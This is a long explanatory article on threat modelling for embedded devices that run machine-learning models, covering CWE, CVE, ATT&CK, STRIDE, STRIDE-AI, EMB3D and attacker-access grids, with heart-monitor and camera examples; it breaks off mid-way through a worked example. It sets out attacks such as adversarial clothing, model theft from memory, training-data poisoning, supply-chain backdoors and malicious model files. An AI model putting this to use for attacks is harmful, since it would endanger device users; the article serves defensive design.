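# Threat modelling for embedded devices that run machine-learning models

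## Background: embedded devices, learned models and the three catalogues

Threat modelling means working out in advance how someone could attack a system and what to do about it. The resulting threat model is a structured account of what the maker wants to protect, who might attack it and how, and what the maker does in response. An embedded AI device is a product with a built-in computer that runs a trained model locally, such as a camera that picks out people or a heart monitor that flags irregular beats.

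The maker of such a device has to list what can go wrong with it, and three public catalogues offer a starting point. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of flaw. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives a number to each flaw disclosed in a specific product. ATT&CK lists what attackers do. The MITRE Corporation, an American non-profit, runs all three.

The three catalogues were designed mostly for ordinary software. CWE started in 2006 as a list of software weaknesses, and MITRE later extended it to hardware. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) excludes most physical attacks from CVE, because a numbering authority should not count one as a vulnerability unless the product has a feature, claim or policy that defends against it. This rule is sensible for a server in a locked room but less suitable for a camera on a lamp post, which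 anyone with a ladder can remove and take away. MITRE also maintains newer catalogues for embedded hardware (EMB3D and the Embedded Systems Threat Matrix) and for attacks on AI systems (ATLAS), so a device maker now has several lists to combine.

### One inference, from lens to motor

A camera above a robot arm might use a neural network to stop the arm when a person comes within reach. Before the camera ships, its maker trains this model by showing it many labelled images and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, until its answers are close to the labels. Training usually happens on large computers far from the device. The device only does inference, which means running new images through the network while the weights stay fixed.

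Training normally produces weights of 32 bits each. A detector with three million of them would take up 12 megabytes, more than many small devices can spare. Quantisation stores the weights, and the intermediate results that engineers call activations, in fewer bits. With eight bits per weight the same detector needs 3 megabytes. In the usual scheme an integer *q* between −128 and 127 stands for the real number

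*r* = *S* × (*q* − *Z*)

where *S* is a step size and *Z* is the integer that stands for zero. Let *S* be 0.02 and *Z* be 0. A weight of 0.513 is then 25.65 steps, which rounds to 26, and the device computes with 0.52 instead. For numbers inside the range the error is at most half a step. Over many layers such errors can add up, so the model in the camera is not quite the model that the maker trained, and a test of the one does not fully cover the other.

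When someone walks towards the arm, the image sensor turns the incoming light into digital values. Preprocessing code crops the picture, shrinks it to perhaps 320 by 320 pixels with three colour values each, and scales the resulting 307,200 numbers to the range that the model expects. A runtime, the software library that executes models, has already read the model file from storage and set aside memory for it. The runtime now executes the network layer by layer. Most of the arithmetic runs on an accelerator, a processor built for the many multiplications and additions in neural networks. The main processor performs any operation that the accelerator does not support.

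The model outputs the corner coordinates of boxes in the image and a "person" score for each box. A last piece of code drops the boxes with low scores and merges duplicates. If any box remains, the camera sends a message to the arm's controller, which cuts the motor. With a threshold of 0.50, the arm stops if the highest score is 0.51 but keeps moving if it is 0.49.

Most of this path is conventional engineering. An attacker who can forge the message "nobody here" on the cable to the controller does not need to fool the model, and a threat model that covers only the neural network will miss this attack. The model file is unusual because the operating system treats it as data, like a photograph or a settings file, yet it shapes the device's behaviour as much as any program on it.

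### Weakness, vulnerability and technique

CWE, CVE and ATT&CK describe different things, and confusing them quickly leads to errors in a threat model. The buffer overflow, an old and common programming error, appears in all three.

A buffer is a fixed-size region of memory that a program sets aside for data such as an input. A buffer overflow occurs when the program copies in more data than the buffer can hold and overwrites adjacent memory. If the buffer is on the stack, where a program keeps its local variables, the overflow can overwrite the return address, which tells the processor where to continue when the current function ends. An attacker who overwrites that address can make the processor run code of their choice.

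The *weakness* here is CWE-121, "Stack-based Buffer Overflow". A weakness is a type of flaw, which MITRE's *About CWE* defines as a condition in software, firmware, hardware or a service that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to vulnerabilities. CWE-121 is a pattern to look for, and would exist even if no product on the market had it.

The CVE Program defines a *vulnerability* as existing where a particular product contains at least one weakness, such as this error, and an attacker can use it to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. One example is in the chip maker Realtek's software kit, which manufacturers build into wireless devices. *CVE-2021-35395 Detail*, an entry in the vulnerability database of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers versions 2.x up to 3.4.14B of the kit. The kit's web server, which owners use to configure the device,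 copies several values from web requests without checking their length. How easily an attacker can exploit this varies by product, because some manufacturers shipped the server unchanged and others added their own login or removed features.

In ATT&CK, exploiting the overflow is a *technique*, a way for an attacker to reach a tactical goal. The goal here is to get in, so the exploit falls under MITRE's *Exploit Public-Facing Application* (2018), a technique listed under the tactic "Initial Access". The entry covers any flaw in any exposed program, including buffer overflows and database errors. The classification depends more on the attacker's position than on the type of flaw. If someone already inside the home network uses the same Realtek overflow to reach a second device, ATT&CK classifies this as exploiting a remote service, a different technique under the tactic "Lateral Movement".

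So there is no fixed mapping from a weakness to a technique. For example, in a review by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), six CWE types mapped to 26 ATT&CK techniques, Lagonsin reported in *CISA warns of persistent software flaws in exploits* (2026).

The links between the catalogues are also incomplete. The description of CVE-2021-35395 combines six stack overflows with two flaws that let an attacker run commands. NIST entered only "Other" in the field for the weakness type, so a search of that field for CWE-121 would miss the record, even though MITRE's *CWE-121* cites these overflows as an example that attackers have exploited in the wild. Newer records can be more specific. *CVE-2026-57881* (2026), published by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes an overflow in the remote login of two GeoVision models, GV-LPC2011 and GV-LPC2211. It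 lists CWE-121 as the weakness type and gives a severity of 9.8 out of 10.

### What each catalogue contains, and who runs it

CISA sponsors CWE, and MITRE manages it through a research institute it operates for the US Department of Homeland Security. An entry describes the weakness, its usual consequences, the stage of development at which it is introduced, and ways to detect and prevent it, often with a short example of flawed code. Entries form a hierarchy. CWE-121, for example, is a variant of the broader CWE-787, "Out-of-bounds Write". Version 5.0 came out on 28 October 2026 with 956 weaknesses among 1,477 entries, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). The other entries include groupings and views, which sort the weaknesses for a particular reader, such as a hardware designer. The new version also lets an entry name development phases specific to AI or hardware. This helps describe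 flaws introduced during training, a phase that ordinary software does not have, although few entries cover AI so far.

CVE works differently because MITRE does not write most of it. More than 530 numbering authorities, most of them software vendors, assign numbers within their own fields, as Rijo explains in *CVE* (2026). A record holds the number, a description, the affected products and versions, and links to advisories. Other organisations may then add a severity score and a CWE type. CISA funds the programme, and its contract with MITRE nearly ended in 2025 but was saved at the last minute, as Starks notes in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (2026).

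The CVE list began in 1999 with 321 entries and now has more than 300,000. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* counts 17,223 new records in November 2026, against 3,009 in November 2025. Its monthly counts add up to about 109,000 for the year to 5 December, compared with about 48,000 for all of 2025. A large jump coincided with Anthropic's announcement in April of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find vulnerabilities on its own. Changes in reporting also affect the totals. In 2024 the Linux project began assigning CVE numbers to thousands of bug fixes, which raised the counts without making Linux any less safe. With so many new records each month, a device maker's search of CVE is out of date within weeks.

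ATT&CK is the smallest of the three. An entry gives the technique a number, places it under a tactic, and lists the platforms it applies to, real attackers who used it, countermeasures and ways to detect it. MITRE (2026) describes the knowledge base as grounded in real-world observations. This keeps speculation out, but an attack known only from laboratories may not be added until it has been seen in the real world. Many attacks on learned models are of this kind, which is one reason MITRE keeps ATLAS as a separate knowledge base.

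Version 20, of October 2026, divides into three matrices with the following contents, as listed in MITRE's *Updates* (2026):

| Matrix | Subject | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | office computers, servers, cloud services, network equipment | 15 | 227 | 479 |
| Mobile | phones and tablets | 12 | 78 | 47 |
| ICS | industrial control systems, such as those of power plants and waterworks | 12 | 78 | 26 |

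The camera above the robot arm does not fit neatly into any of the three catalogues. If it runs Linux, much of the Enterprise matrix applies. The ICS matrix is also relevant, because the camera sits in a factory and can stop a machine. MITRE's *Exploit Public-Facing Application* appears in both matrices, and the ICS version describes it as a way into an industrial network. If the camera has a bare microcontroller without a full operating system, it is not among the platforms named in the Enterprise version of that entry (Windows, macOS, Linux, network devices and several kinds of virtual or cloud machine).

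### The four questions and STRIDE

Catalogues supply entries. They do not tell a team where to begin or when to stop, and for that most practitioners use four questions, which the security engineer Adam Shostack made popular:

1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good job?

For the second question, engineers often go through their design with STRIDE, a checklist that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg drew up at Microsoft in 1999. The name is made of the initials of six kinds of threat:

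- **Spoofing:** an attacker poses as someone or something else, for instance by feeding the runtime pictures from a false camera.
- **Tampering:** an attacker changes data or code, such as the weights in storage.
- **Repudiation:** someone denies having done a thing, and no log proves otherwise.
- **Information disclosure:** an attacker reads what should stay secret, such as stored images or the model itself.
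- **Denial of service:** an attacker keeps the device from doing its work, or from doing it in time.
- **Elevation of privilege:** an attacker gains rights that the maker never granted, for instance full control by way of the login page.

Suppose that a person walks up to the robot arm in a jacket whose pattern makes the detector miss people. This is an adversarial example, an input altered so that a model gives a wrong output. It does not clearly fit any of the six categories, because nobody posed as another user or changed anything on the device, and the sensor and runtime both worked correctly. A team can call it spoofing or tampering by using the term loosely, and many teams do, but the checklist would not have helped them identify the threat.

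### Why a learned model strains the scheme

The catalogues describe much of an embedded AI device well. For example, if a runtime overflows a stack buffer while reading a malformed model file, the flaw is CWE-121, whether or not the file contains a neural network. The catalogues describe faults in what the model has learned less well.

A programmer can trace a buffer overflow to the line that lacks a length check, but the jacket error has no such line. It arises from the combined effect of millions of weights, which were learned from training images that perhaps contained few people in patterned clothes. Each weight is a valid number, so an inspector who read all three million would not find the fault.

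The fault is also a matter of degree. An input that is too long for its buffer overflows it every time, whereas a detector has an error rate even when nobody attacks it. Suppose it misses a person in 3 frames out of 100 and its maker has accepted this. The misses are not independent, since whatever hides a person in one frame is usually still there in the next. If they were independent, ten in a row would happen less than once in a quadrillion tries, and the arm would be very safe. An attacker also looks for a jacket that hides the wearer from the detector, rather than drawing frames at random. The average error rate is therefore a poor measure of the risk under attack, and it is unclear what error rate makes a known limitation a vulnerability.

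Flaws in a model are also harder to repair. A programmer can remove the overflow by adding the missing check. The maker of the detector can retrain it with pictures of the jacket, but this changes weights throughout the network. It may only make the trick less reliable, and it may spoil results that used to be right. The CVE Program's rules advise separate numbers for flaws that a supplier can fix independently, which is difficult to apply when retraining may partly fix a dozen faults at once. The same rules forbid a numbering body to reject a flaw merely because it involves machine learning, but it is still disputed whether a fault in a model should have a CVE number at all.

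The best defence is therefore often outside the model. A light curtain in front of the robot arm, wired straight to the motor's power supply, stops the arm whatever the person is wearing.

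## Describing the device, its model and the attacker's access

The first of the four questions, "What are we working on?", needs a written answer before anyone consults a threat catalogue. Most teams answer it with a list of what they want to protect and a data-flow diagram, which shows how data moves through the product.

The diagram has symbols for running code, for stored data, for people and systems outside the maker's control, and for the data that flows between them. Dashed lines mark trust boundaries, where data passes between parts with different levels of trust. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* says the receiving side may have to treat such data as untrusted and check it before using it. The team then applies STRIDE to each element of the diagram.

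These symbols come from software engineering, and none of them obviously fits a microphone or a motor. To test how much this matters, Liebl, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling*, asked 26 students to find threats to a shoulder-worn robot that works as a voice assistant and health monitor. One group used the ordinary symbols, and the other also had symbols for sensors, actuators and communication ports. The second group found 49.9 relevant attack scenarios on average, against 27.3 in the first. In the first group, 58% left out the microphone, nobody drew the battery, and only 8% drew JTAG, a debugging port through which an attacker may be able to read the device's memory. The drawing tool offered the second group ready-made symbols for parts like these, so the reminder may have helped the students as much as the notation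 did. A team can get much the same reminder by consulting the hardware parts list while drawing the diagram.

### The inventory

A heart monitor worn on the chest, for example, runs a model on its own processor and sends an alert to a clinic through the wearer's phone. A first sketch of the device might use a single box labelled "model", between the electrodes and the alert, to represent several assets that fail in different ways. An asset loses confidentiality when someone reads it without permission, integrity when someone changes it, and availability when it is not there in time.

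| Asset | Loss of confidentiality | Loss of integrity | Loss of availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Outsiders learn about the patients whose recordings the maker used | The model learns wrong answers | The maker cannot retrain the model or trace a fault |
| Model file | A competitor copies it, or an attacker studies it for errors | Every inference after the next start uses the altered model | The monitor starts without a model |
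| Weights in memory | As for the file, even if the maker encrypts the file | Results change while the file still passes its check | Inference stops |
| Runtime | An attacker learns its version and so its known flaws | Altered code can falsify any result or leak any input | Inference stops |
| Accelerator and driver | Other software reads weights or intermediate results | The arithmetic goes wrong, or results land in the wrong place | The main processor takes over, more slowly and at a cost in battery life |
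| Inputs | Outsiders read the wearer's heart signal | The model judges a signal that the heart never produced | The monitor has nothing to judge |
| Outputs | Outsiders learn of a heart condition | The clinic gets a false alarm, or none | The alert comes too late |
| Update path | An attacker obtains each new model | An attacker's model reaches every monitor sold | Known flaws stay open |

The model file and the weights in memory contain the same numbers but need separate rows. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks on models in smartphones, argues that protection has to cover every form in which a device stores, loads or transforms its model. The accelerator has its own row because it often fetches data from memory without going through the main processor. In a case study of one accelerator, *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) points out that an attacker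 who gains control of these memory paths could expose or redirect parameters, activations or outputs.

"Inputs" should include the preprocessing code as well as the raw signal. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) lists an attack that changed only this code in phone apps, for instance the step that resizes an image, and had a success rate of 82% across 320 apps.

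This kind of inventory is becoming a formal requirement. AI News reports that ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires developers and operators to keep a full list of assets, including how they depend on each other and connect. Microsoft says in its advice on threat modelling for AI that teams often under-protect abstract assets such as correctness. The heart monitor's most important asset is the wearer's safety, which is not a component and depends mainly on the integrity and availability of the outputs.

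Published defences are a poor guide to which cells matter most. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed papers from 2019 to 2025. About a quarter of the attack papers and half of the defence papers dealt with stealing the model, while about a third of the attack papers and none of the defence papers dealt with adversarial examples. This imbalance may partly reflect the search terms, which included obfuscation and trusted execution but not adversarial training. Still, a maker who starts from the available defences could easily protect the model from theft but leave it open to adversarial examples that make it miss heart attacks.

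### STRIDE-AI: from assets to threats

The inventory lists consequences but not yet threats. *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022) proposes a method, STRIDE-AI, for deriving threats from consequences.

The analyst first follows the model through its life cycle, from requirements through data collection, training, tuning and deployment to maintenance, and lists the assets that each stage creates or uses. Mauri and Damiani sort these assets into data, models, actors, processes, tools and artefacts such as the hardware design. The list includes assets that are not on the finished device, such as validation data, which are recordings that the maker leaves out of the training data and uses to decide when to stop training.

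The analyst then looks for each asset's failure modes, the ways it can fail to do its job. This procedure comes from safety engineering, where it is called failure mode and effects analysis. The analyst lists what the asset should do and must not do, records which other assets it relies on, and looks for defects and their causes and effects. For instance, validation data fails if someone alters it, possibly by changing just one item, so that the measured error jumps and training stops too early.

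The next step links failures to security properties, which Mauri and Damiani redefine for machine learning. Each property is the opposite of one STRIDE threat:

| Property | Meaning for a learned model | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | One can verify that this model produced the output | Spoofing |
| Integrity | Unauthorised parties cannot change or add to information used or generated in the model's life cycle | Tampering |
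| Non-repudiation | Nobody can deny that the model produced the output | Repudiation |
| Confidentiality | An inference reveals only its own input and output | Information disclosure |
| Availability | The model gives useful outputs, clearly different from random noise | Denial of service |
| Authorisation | Only authorised parties can submit inputs and receive outputs | Elevation of privilege |

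They define confidentiality more exactly for training data. Let *F* be a model trained on the data set *f*, and let *F′* be a model trained on *f* − {*e*} + {*r*}, the same set with one entry *e* replaced by a random entry *r*. The set is confidential if, for every *e*, someone who observes *F* can infer the same about *e* as someone who observes *F′*. For the heart monitor, this means that being in the training set reveals nothing about a patient. A nearest-neighbour classifier fails this test completely, because it stores the training examples and labels a new case by finding the most similar one. A neural network fails it partially, because each recording usually shifts the weights a little, so in practice the maker has to decide how much leakage to accept.

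The definition of authorisation suits a web service better than a device with a sensor, since a camera in a public place, for example, takes input from anyone who walks past.

Finally, the analyst reads the threats off the published tables, which have gaps for embedded devices. The tables list confidentiality, availability and authorisation for model parameters, but not integrity, and only confidentiality for the hardware design. An attacker who can change bits in memory threatens the integrity of both. The row for deployed models lists all six properties, so a careful analyst would still reach tampering, but nothing there indicates that it can happen in the chip. The tables also don't show which threat the patterned jacket falls under, because Mauri and Damiani list evasion under deployed models, the row with all six threats.

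The use case is a system that predicts equipment failures at solar power stations run by the energy company Lightsource. Sensors send measurements to data loggers, which sign them. The company's platform removes identifying details and passes the data to a separate analytics platform, where the model runs. The model's predictions go back to a dashboard that staff use to plan maintenance.

The threats to the stream of training data were spoofing and tampering. Mauri and Damiani split tampering into injecting false measurements and changing the labels on real ones. The loggers' signatures rule out the injection but not the relabelling, because the company's platform adds the labels after the loggers have signed. Mauri and Damiani also found that someone with remote access could move the trained model's computation from the graphics processor to the main processor. This would double the delay,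 so predictions would arrive out of date.

They then scored the threats with DREAD, which averages five ratings from 1 to 10, such as damage and ease of exploitation. Spoofing the data scored 4.0, tampering with it 4.4 and tampering with the model 5.2. All three count as medium risk, so the scores are little help in setting priorities. Mauri and Damiani describe DREAD as subjective and fit only for a quick first look. The finding about the labels is more useful, and it came from following the data step by step. The case is a weak test of the method because nobody attacked the system or analysed it with another method for comparison, and the model ran on a remote platform rather than on a device in the field.

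The method also needs people who know both security and machine learning. Marchal, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *Security Threat Modeling for AI-Based System Architecture*, found that generic threat-modelling methods have little practical value without experienced security experts, and that frameworks written for machine learning also require considerable knowledge of machine learning. STRIDE-AI's list of questions helps, but someone still has to know about attacks such as label flipping.

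### What the attacker can reach, and what for

Whether a threat is realistic depends on the attacker's access. *Survey of Attacks and Defenses on Edge-Deployed Neural Networks* (Isakov, Gadepally and colleagues, 2019) arranges known attacks in a grid by the attacker's access and goal. Access ranges from ordinary use of the device, through measuring its timing or power consumption, to probing the circuit board and opening the chip. Attacks during training form an extra category. The goals are stopping the device, violating the user's privacy, stealing the model and corrupting its results.

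*Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026) uses four attacker profiles instead. A1 can choose inputs and see outputs, A2 controls software on the device, A3 has physical possession of the device, and A4 also has a laboratory that can open chips. The paper treats supply-chain attacks and stolen signing keys as separate scenarios. The grid below keeps the four goals from 2019 but divides access somewhat differently, because on an embedded device it matters whether the attacker is in front of the sensor or on the network.

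| Access | Violate privacy | Copy the model | Corrupt results | Stop or slow the device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only (A1) | Test whether a person's data was in the training set | Train an imitation on the answers | Search for inputs that the model gets wrong | Keep the device busy until the battery is empty |
| Control of the scene before the sensor (A1) | Little | Little, unless the outputs are visible | Change what the sensor measures | Blind the sensor |
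| Network access | Read results in transit | Intercept an update | Forge or replay results | Block alerts and updates |
| Code on the device (A2) | Read inputs from memory | Copy decrypted weights | Change preprocessing, weights or results | Take up the processor or accelerator |
| Physical possession (A3, A4) | Read stored recordings | Read storage, or measure power use | Rewrite storage, or disturb the chip | Switch it off or destroy it |
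| Supply chain | Add code that sends data out | Take a copy before delivery | Ship a model with a backdoor, hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off | Ship a model that wastes energy |

The rows are not strictly ordered from weaker to stronger access. Oesch and colleagues note that software alone can cause some hardware faults, and that someone who holds a device does not automatically control its protected code. They also say a security claim should state the attacker's budget in queries, time, equipment and captured devices. The claim that a monitor "resists physical attack" means little unless the maker also says whether the attacker has one monitor for an afternoon or fifty for six months.

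The inventory should record whether the device's accelerator skips zeros, as some do to save time and energy, because this affects whether an attacker can slow the model down. Huang and colleagues describe an attack that poisons the training data so that more of the network's activations are non-zero. On an accelerator that skips zeros, the poisoned model runs slower and uses more power but stays just as accurate. On other hardware, the attack may have no effect. In 2019, before this attack appeared, Isakov and colleagues thought that an attacker could slow down only networks whose workload depends on the input, because a plain feed-forward network does the same work for every input.

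How likely an attacker is to have the access in each row depends on the product. For phones, Huang and colleagues consider control of the input a strong assumption, since the owner decides where to point the camera. They consider access to the model more practical because every buyer receives a copy. The heart monitor is similar. Anyone can enter a street camera's view, so controlling its input may be the easiest attack. Network access can also be easy to get. Oesch and colleagues recount that in 2021 attackers got into 150,000 live cameras from Verkada, which had not required strong passwords or set up proper network controls.

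Attackers can also combine rows. For example, an attacker could buy a monitor, extract its model at leisure, find signals it misjudges and use them against another person's monitor. A team should therefore fill in the grid for a device the attacker owns, then again for the victim's device, including what the attacker learned from the first.

### Weights at rest, at boot and in use

Oesch and colleagues point out that a maker can encrypt the weights in storage and authenticate them at boot but still expose them at runtime. The trust boundary around the weights moves as the device starts up, so the diagram needs to show a separate boundary for storage, boot and runtime.

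The weights are encrypted *at rest* in flash memory. Someone who removes the memory chip gets an unreadable file, provided the key is stored elsewhere, such as in a protected part of the processor. The boundary encloses the key, but the flash memory can be outside it.

At boot, the device checks a digital signature on its software and on the model file. A valid signature shows that the maker approved the file. It does not keep the contents secret or show that the model behaves well, because a backdoor inserted before signing passes the check. An old version with a known flaw also passes, unless the device rejects earlier versions.

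*In use*, the weights have to be readable, because an ordinary accelerator computes with unencrypted numbers. The runtime decrypts them into working memory, so the boundary has to enclose the operating system, the driver, the accelerator and the wires between the chips. Attackers already exploit this on phones. Huang and colleagues describe several tools that copy an app's model from memory after the app has decrypted it. Tsiatsikas and colleagues give the success rate of one of these tools, DeMistify, as 83% on 1,511 apps. A sealed monitor is harder to instrument than a phone app, but encrypting the model file would not stop the same approach.

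A trusted execution environment, an isolated region that the rest of the system cannot read or modify, can narrow the trust boundary. On small devices it usually has little memory, so most designs place only part of the model inside. Oesch and colleagues give the example of Slalom, which sends the heavy arithmetic to an ordinary accelerator and verifies the results. This protects the integrity of the computation, but the accelerator still has access to the weights.

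Such designs also come with assumptions that belong in the threat model. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) protects a model on a microcontroller against an attacker who controls all the ordinary software. It assumes secure boot and excludes side channels, fault injection and denial of service. A maker who adopts it has covered much of the row "code on the device" but almost none of "physical possession". Physical attacks are a real concern. *C8s* (2026), a design for cloud servers, cites three attacks from 2024 and 2025 that broke current trusted environments through physical access to the running hardware, and embedded devices often lack the locked doors that protect servers.

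The maker can also withhold the weights or the key until the device proves that it runs approved software. This procedure is called remote attestation, and Microsoft (2026) recommends it for AI on devices that customers hold. However, the proof only shows the device's state when the key arrives, and someone may take over the software later.

### Common mistakes in the diagram

A team that applies STRIDE to a single box called "model" will list "tampering" once and probably address it only with a signature on the model file. That signature does not protect the weights in memory, the preprocessing code or the result on its way to the phone.

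Another mistake is to copy the boundaries of a cloud service. *From Models to Services* (2026) draws five boundaries for a model that customers reach over the internet, including one between the customer and the interface and one between different customers on the same machine. The provider can count queries at the interface and block an account that sends too many. Nobody counts the queries when the owner of a heart monitor feeds it signals for a month. The boundary between customers matters little on a device with one user, and the boundary around the provider's premises is gone because the model sits in the customer's home. Revocation is also weaker, because the maker can cut a stolen monitor off from updates but cannot take back weights that someone has already copied. The supply-chain boundary still applies, and becomes more important if one bad update can reach every device.

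Teams also tend to end the diagram at the model's output. In the heart monitor, other code then decides how many irregular beats trigger an alarm, the phone passes the alarm on, and someone at the clinic has to see it. An attacker can raise the threshold or mute the phone's notifications without changing the model, so the diagram should continue to the person or machine that acts on the output.

The description should also show which functions the device's own defences can disable. Some chips erase their keys when they detect tampering, and Oesch and colleagues warn that an attacker who can trigger this erasure deliberately may be able to shut down a heart monitor at a critical moment.

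## Listing the threats to the device itself

STRIDE's six categories are too broad to show a team where to look. "Tampering" could mean a forged update, a rewritten memory chip or a changed setting, and each needs a different defence. EMB3D lists more specific threats to an embedded device's hardware and conventional software. MITRE developed it with the security firms Red Balloon Security and Narf Industries, and began publishing it in 2024. *The EMB3D™ Threat Model for Embedded Devices* (Hahn, Cyprus and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a repository of known threats to equipment in sectors such as energy, water, medicine and transport.

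The catalogue lists device properties, threats and mitigations, and links them to one another. MITRE's *Getting Started* describes the procedure. The team selects the properties its device has, receives a list of candidate threats, decides which apply and how much risk they pose, and then checks whether the device has suitable mitigations.

### From properties to candidate threats

A property is a fact about the device, such as "Device includes a bootloader". MITRE's *Properties Mapper* shows properties as tick boxes under hardware, system software, application software and networking. Ticking a box may reveal more detailed properties, and the list of threats grows as the team ticks more boxes.

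If the heart monitor has a debugging port, for example, its maker ticks "Device includes a hardware access port (e.g., UART, JTAG)". This brings up three threats. An attacker could use the port to copy the firmware (the device's built-in software), log in with high privileges, or change memory while the device runs. The port is harder to overlook when a tick box names it than when someone has to remember to draw it.

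The result depends on the boxes being ticked correctly. A manufacturer should know its own product, but a hospital that buys the monitor may have to read the documentation or test a unit. The links are also deliberately coarse. Hahn and colleagues did not try to record every precondition of a threat, so some candidate threats will not apply.

MITRE's *EMB3D™ Threats Enumeration* lists 81 threats: 16 for hardware, 26 for system software, 30 for application software and 9 for networking. None of the threat titles mentions a machine-learning model, and neither do the descriptions of the hardware threats or the 49 properties under system software, application software and networking. According to MITRE's *Version History*, the current version, 2.0.2 of June 2026, made the mapper's selections shareable as links but did not change the content. The most recent new threats, two concerning logs, were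 added in April 2025.

There is no box to tick for "runs a neural network", so the team has to look for threats to the model as a file in storage, as numbers in memory or as data on a wire.

### Judging a candidate

Each threat entry has a description, at least one CWE entry for the underlying weakness, some evidence and, where available, CVE records as examples. It also has one of four maturity levels:

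| Level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Observed adversarial technique | Attackers have used it against embedded devices or critical infrastructure |
| Known exploitable weakness | Attackers have exploited the same type of flaw elsewhere, such as on office computers or phones |
| Proof of concept | Researchers have shown the effect on a realistic target, under reasonable assumptions, and documented it |
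| Theoretic | Published work describes it, but nobody has shown that it works reliably in real conditions |

ATT&CK would leave out most threats at the lower two levels. Hahn and colleagues include them because embedded devices stay in service for a long time, and an attack confined to laboratories today may become common before the device is scrapped. Including them makes EMB3D more useful for protecting a model, since many of the relevant threats are physical and rarely seen outside a laboratory. In the machine-readable edition of the catalogue, MITRE (2025) rates 12 of the 16 hardware threats as proofs of concept, three as known exploitable weaknesses and one as an observed technique.

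A maturity level applies to the attack in the cited evidence, and it is not a probability. For example, the proof of concept for TID-101, the threat of power analysis, is an experiment in which researchers recovered a 16-byte encryption key from an Arduino Uno, a hobbyist's circuit board, by measuring its power consumption. The person detector described earlier has three million one-byte weights, almost 190,000 times as much data. The experiment shows that power consumption leaks secrets, but it does not show that an attacker could copy the detector. To rate that threat, a team needs evidence from attacks on neural networks.

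### Threats that reach the model

Once the model file and the weights in memory are on the list of assets, at least ten EMB3D threats apply to them:

| EMB3D threat | What the attacker does | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| TID-101, TID-102: power and electromagnetic side channels | Measures power use or radiation during operation | May reveal weights or inputs |
| TID-103: microarchitectural side channels | Runs code that infers other programs' data from the processor's behaviour | May reveal weights or inputs |
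| TID-107: unauthorised direct memory access | Uses one chip to read or write memory that it shares with another | Reveals or changes weights, activations or results |
| TID-108: extraction or modification of stored data | Reads or rewrites a storage chip | Copies or replaces the model file |
| TID-109: read-out of a RAM chip | Reads working memory | Copies weights after decryption |
| TID-110: data manipulation by fault injection | Makes the hardware corrupt data, using software alone | Changes weights in memory |
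| TID-211: unauthenticated firmware installation | Supplies a forged update | Replaces the model |
| TID-213: faulty verification of updates | Gets a forged update past a defective check | Replaces the model |
| TID-326: insecure deserialisation | Supplies a file that triggers harmful actions when a program loads it | Takes over the runtime, and with it the model |

The team has to read some properties broadly to obtain this list. TID-107, for example, depends on the property "Device includes discrete chips/devices that have access to the same physical memory". Many accelerators are not discrete chips, because they are on the same piece of silicon as the main processor. But they may also access memory directly, which creates much the same threat, so it is better to tick the box for this property.

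TID-110 has a similar problem. The catalogue links it to DDR DRAM, a common type of memory in which repeated access to some cells can change the contents of neighbouring cells. But the description also covers attacks in which software changes a processor's voltage or clock speed. Those attacks do not require DDR DRAM, so a maker whose device has a different kind of memory should still read the entry.

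An attack that uses a voltage pulse to alter a weight also doesn't fit neatly under either TID-110 or TID-105. TID-110 covers faults that software causes in data. TID-105 covers faults that someone causes physically, such as with a voltage pulse, but its title and most of its description are about making the processor skip or change instructions. The team can record the threat under TID-105 with a note, because one of the experiments under that entry did change data on its way from storage.

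TID-113, on firmware for peripheral chips, is also worth adding. In one case it describes, the main processor stores the peripheral's firmware as an ordinary file, and an attacker changes this file before the device loads it into the peripheral. Many embedded AI devices load a model from a file into an accelerator in the same way when they start up.

### The model file as firmware and as code

EMB3D has well-developed entries for firmware updates and dangerous files, but they apply to a model only if the team decides that a model file belongs in those categories.

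For updates, it makes sense to treat the model as firmware, because the maker produces it, the device cannot do its job without it, and a new version changes what the device does. The model file needs as careful a check as the program that reads it, even though weights are only numbers that the processor never executes. Defences that stop attackers from running their own code do nothing against a bad set of weights.

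The file can also act as code in some formats. Serialisation turns a program's objects into a string of bytes, and deserialisation rebuilds them. Some formats include instructions for the rebuilding, so an attacker who writes the file can include harmful ones. MITRE's *TID-326* rates this as an observed adversarial technique and links it to CWE-502, "Deserialization of Untrusted Data". One of its examples is a flaw in Medtronic's Paceart Optima, a system for data from heart devices, that let an unauthorised user delete, steal or change the data. None of the examples involves a model file, but MITRE's entry for CWE-502 mentions Python's "pickle" format, which developers often use to save models. OffSeq's *CVE-2025-13713* describes a flaw of this type in the function that loads models in Tencent's Hunyuan3D-1, which is not an embedded product.

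Small devices mostly use simpler formats that hold numbers and a list of operations. Loading such a file should not run an attacker's code, though a bug in the loader can still cause a memory error, which EMB3D lists separately as TID-327. The pickle file may instead be on the computer where the maker converts the trained model for the device. An attack there happens before the device exists, so it belongs in the "supply chain" row of the access grid.

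### A worked example: signed firmware, unsigned model

Suppose the heart monitor's maker signs its firmware but updates the model separately, because the model changes more often. The phone app downloads the new model file and passes it to the monitor. The monitor computes a hash, a short value that depends on every byte of the file, and compares it with a hash that came with the download. If they match, it installs the model.

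When selecting the device's properties, the team ticks "Device includes support for firmware/software updates". Thinking of the firmware, it then ticks "Device includes digitally signed firmware (with private key)". The catalogue links this property to TID-213, so the team examines the code that verifies the signature, finds it sound and moves on.

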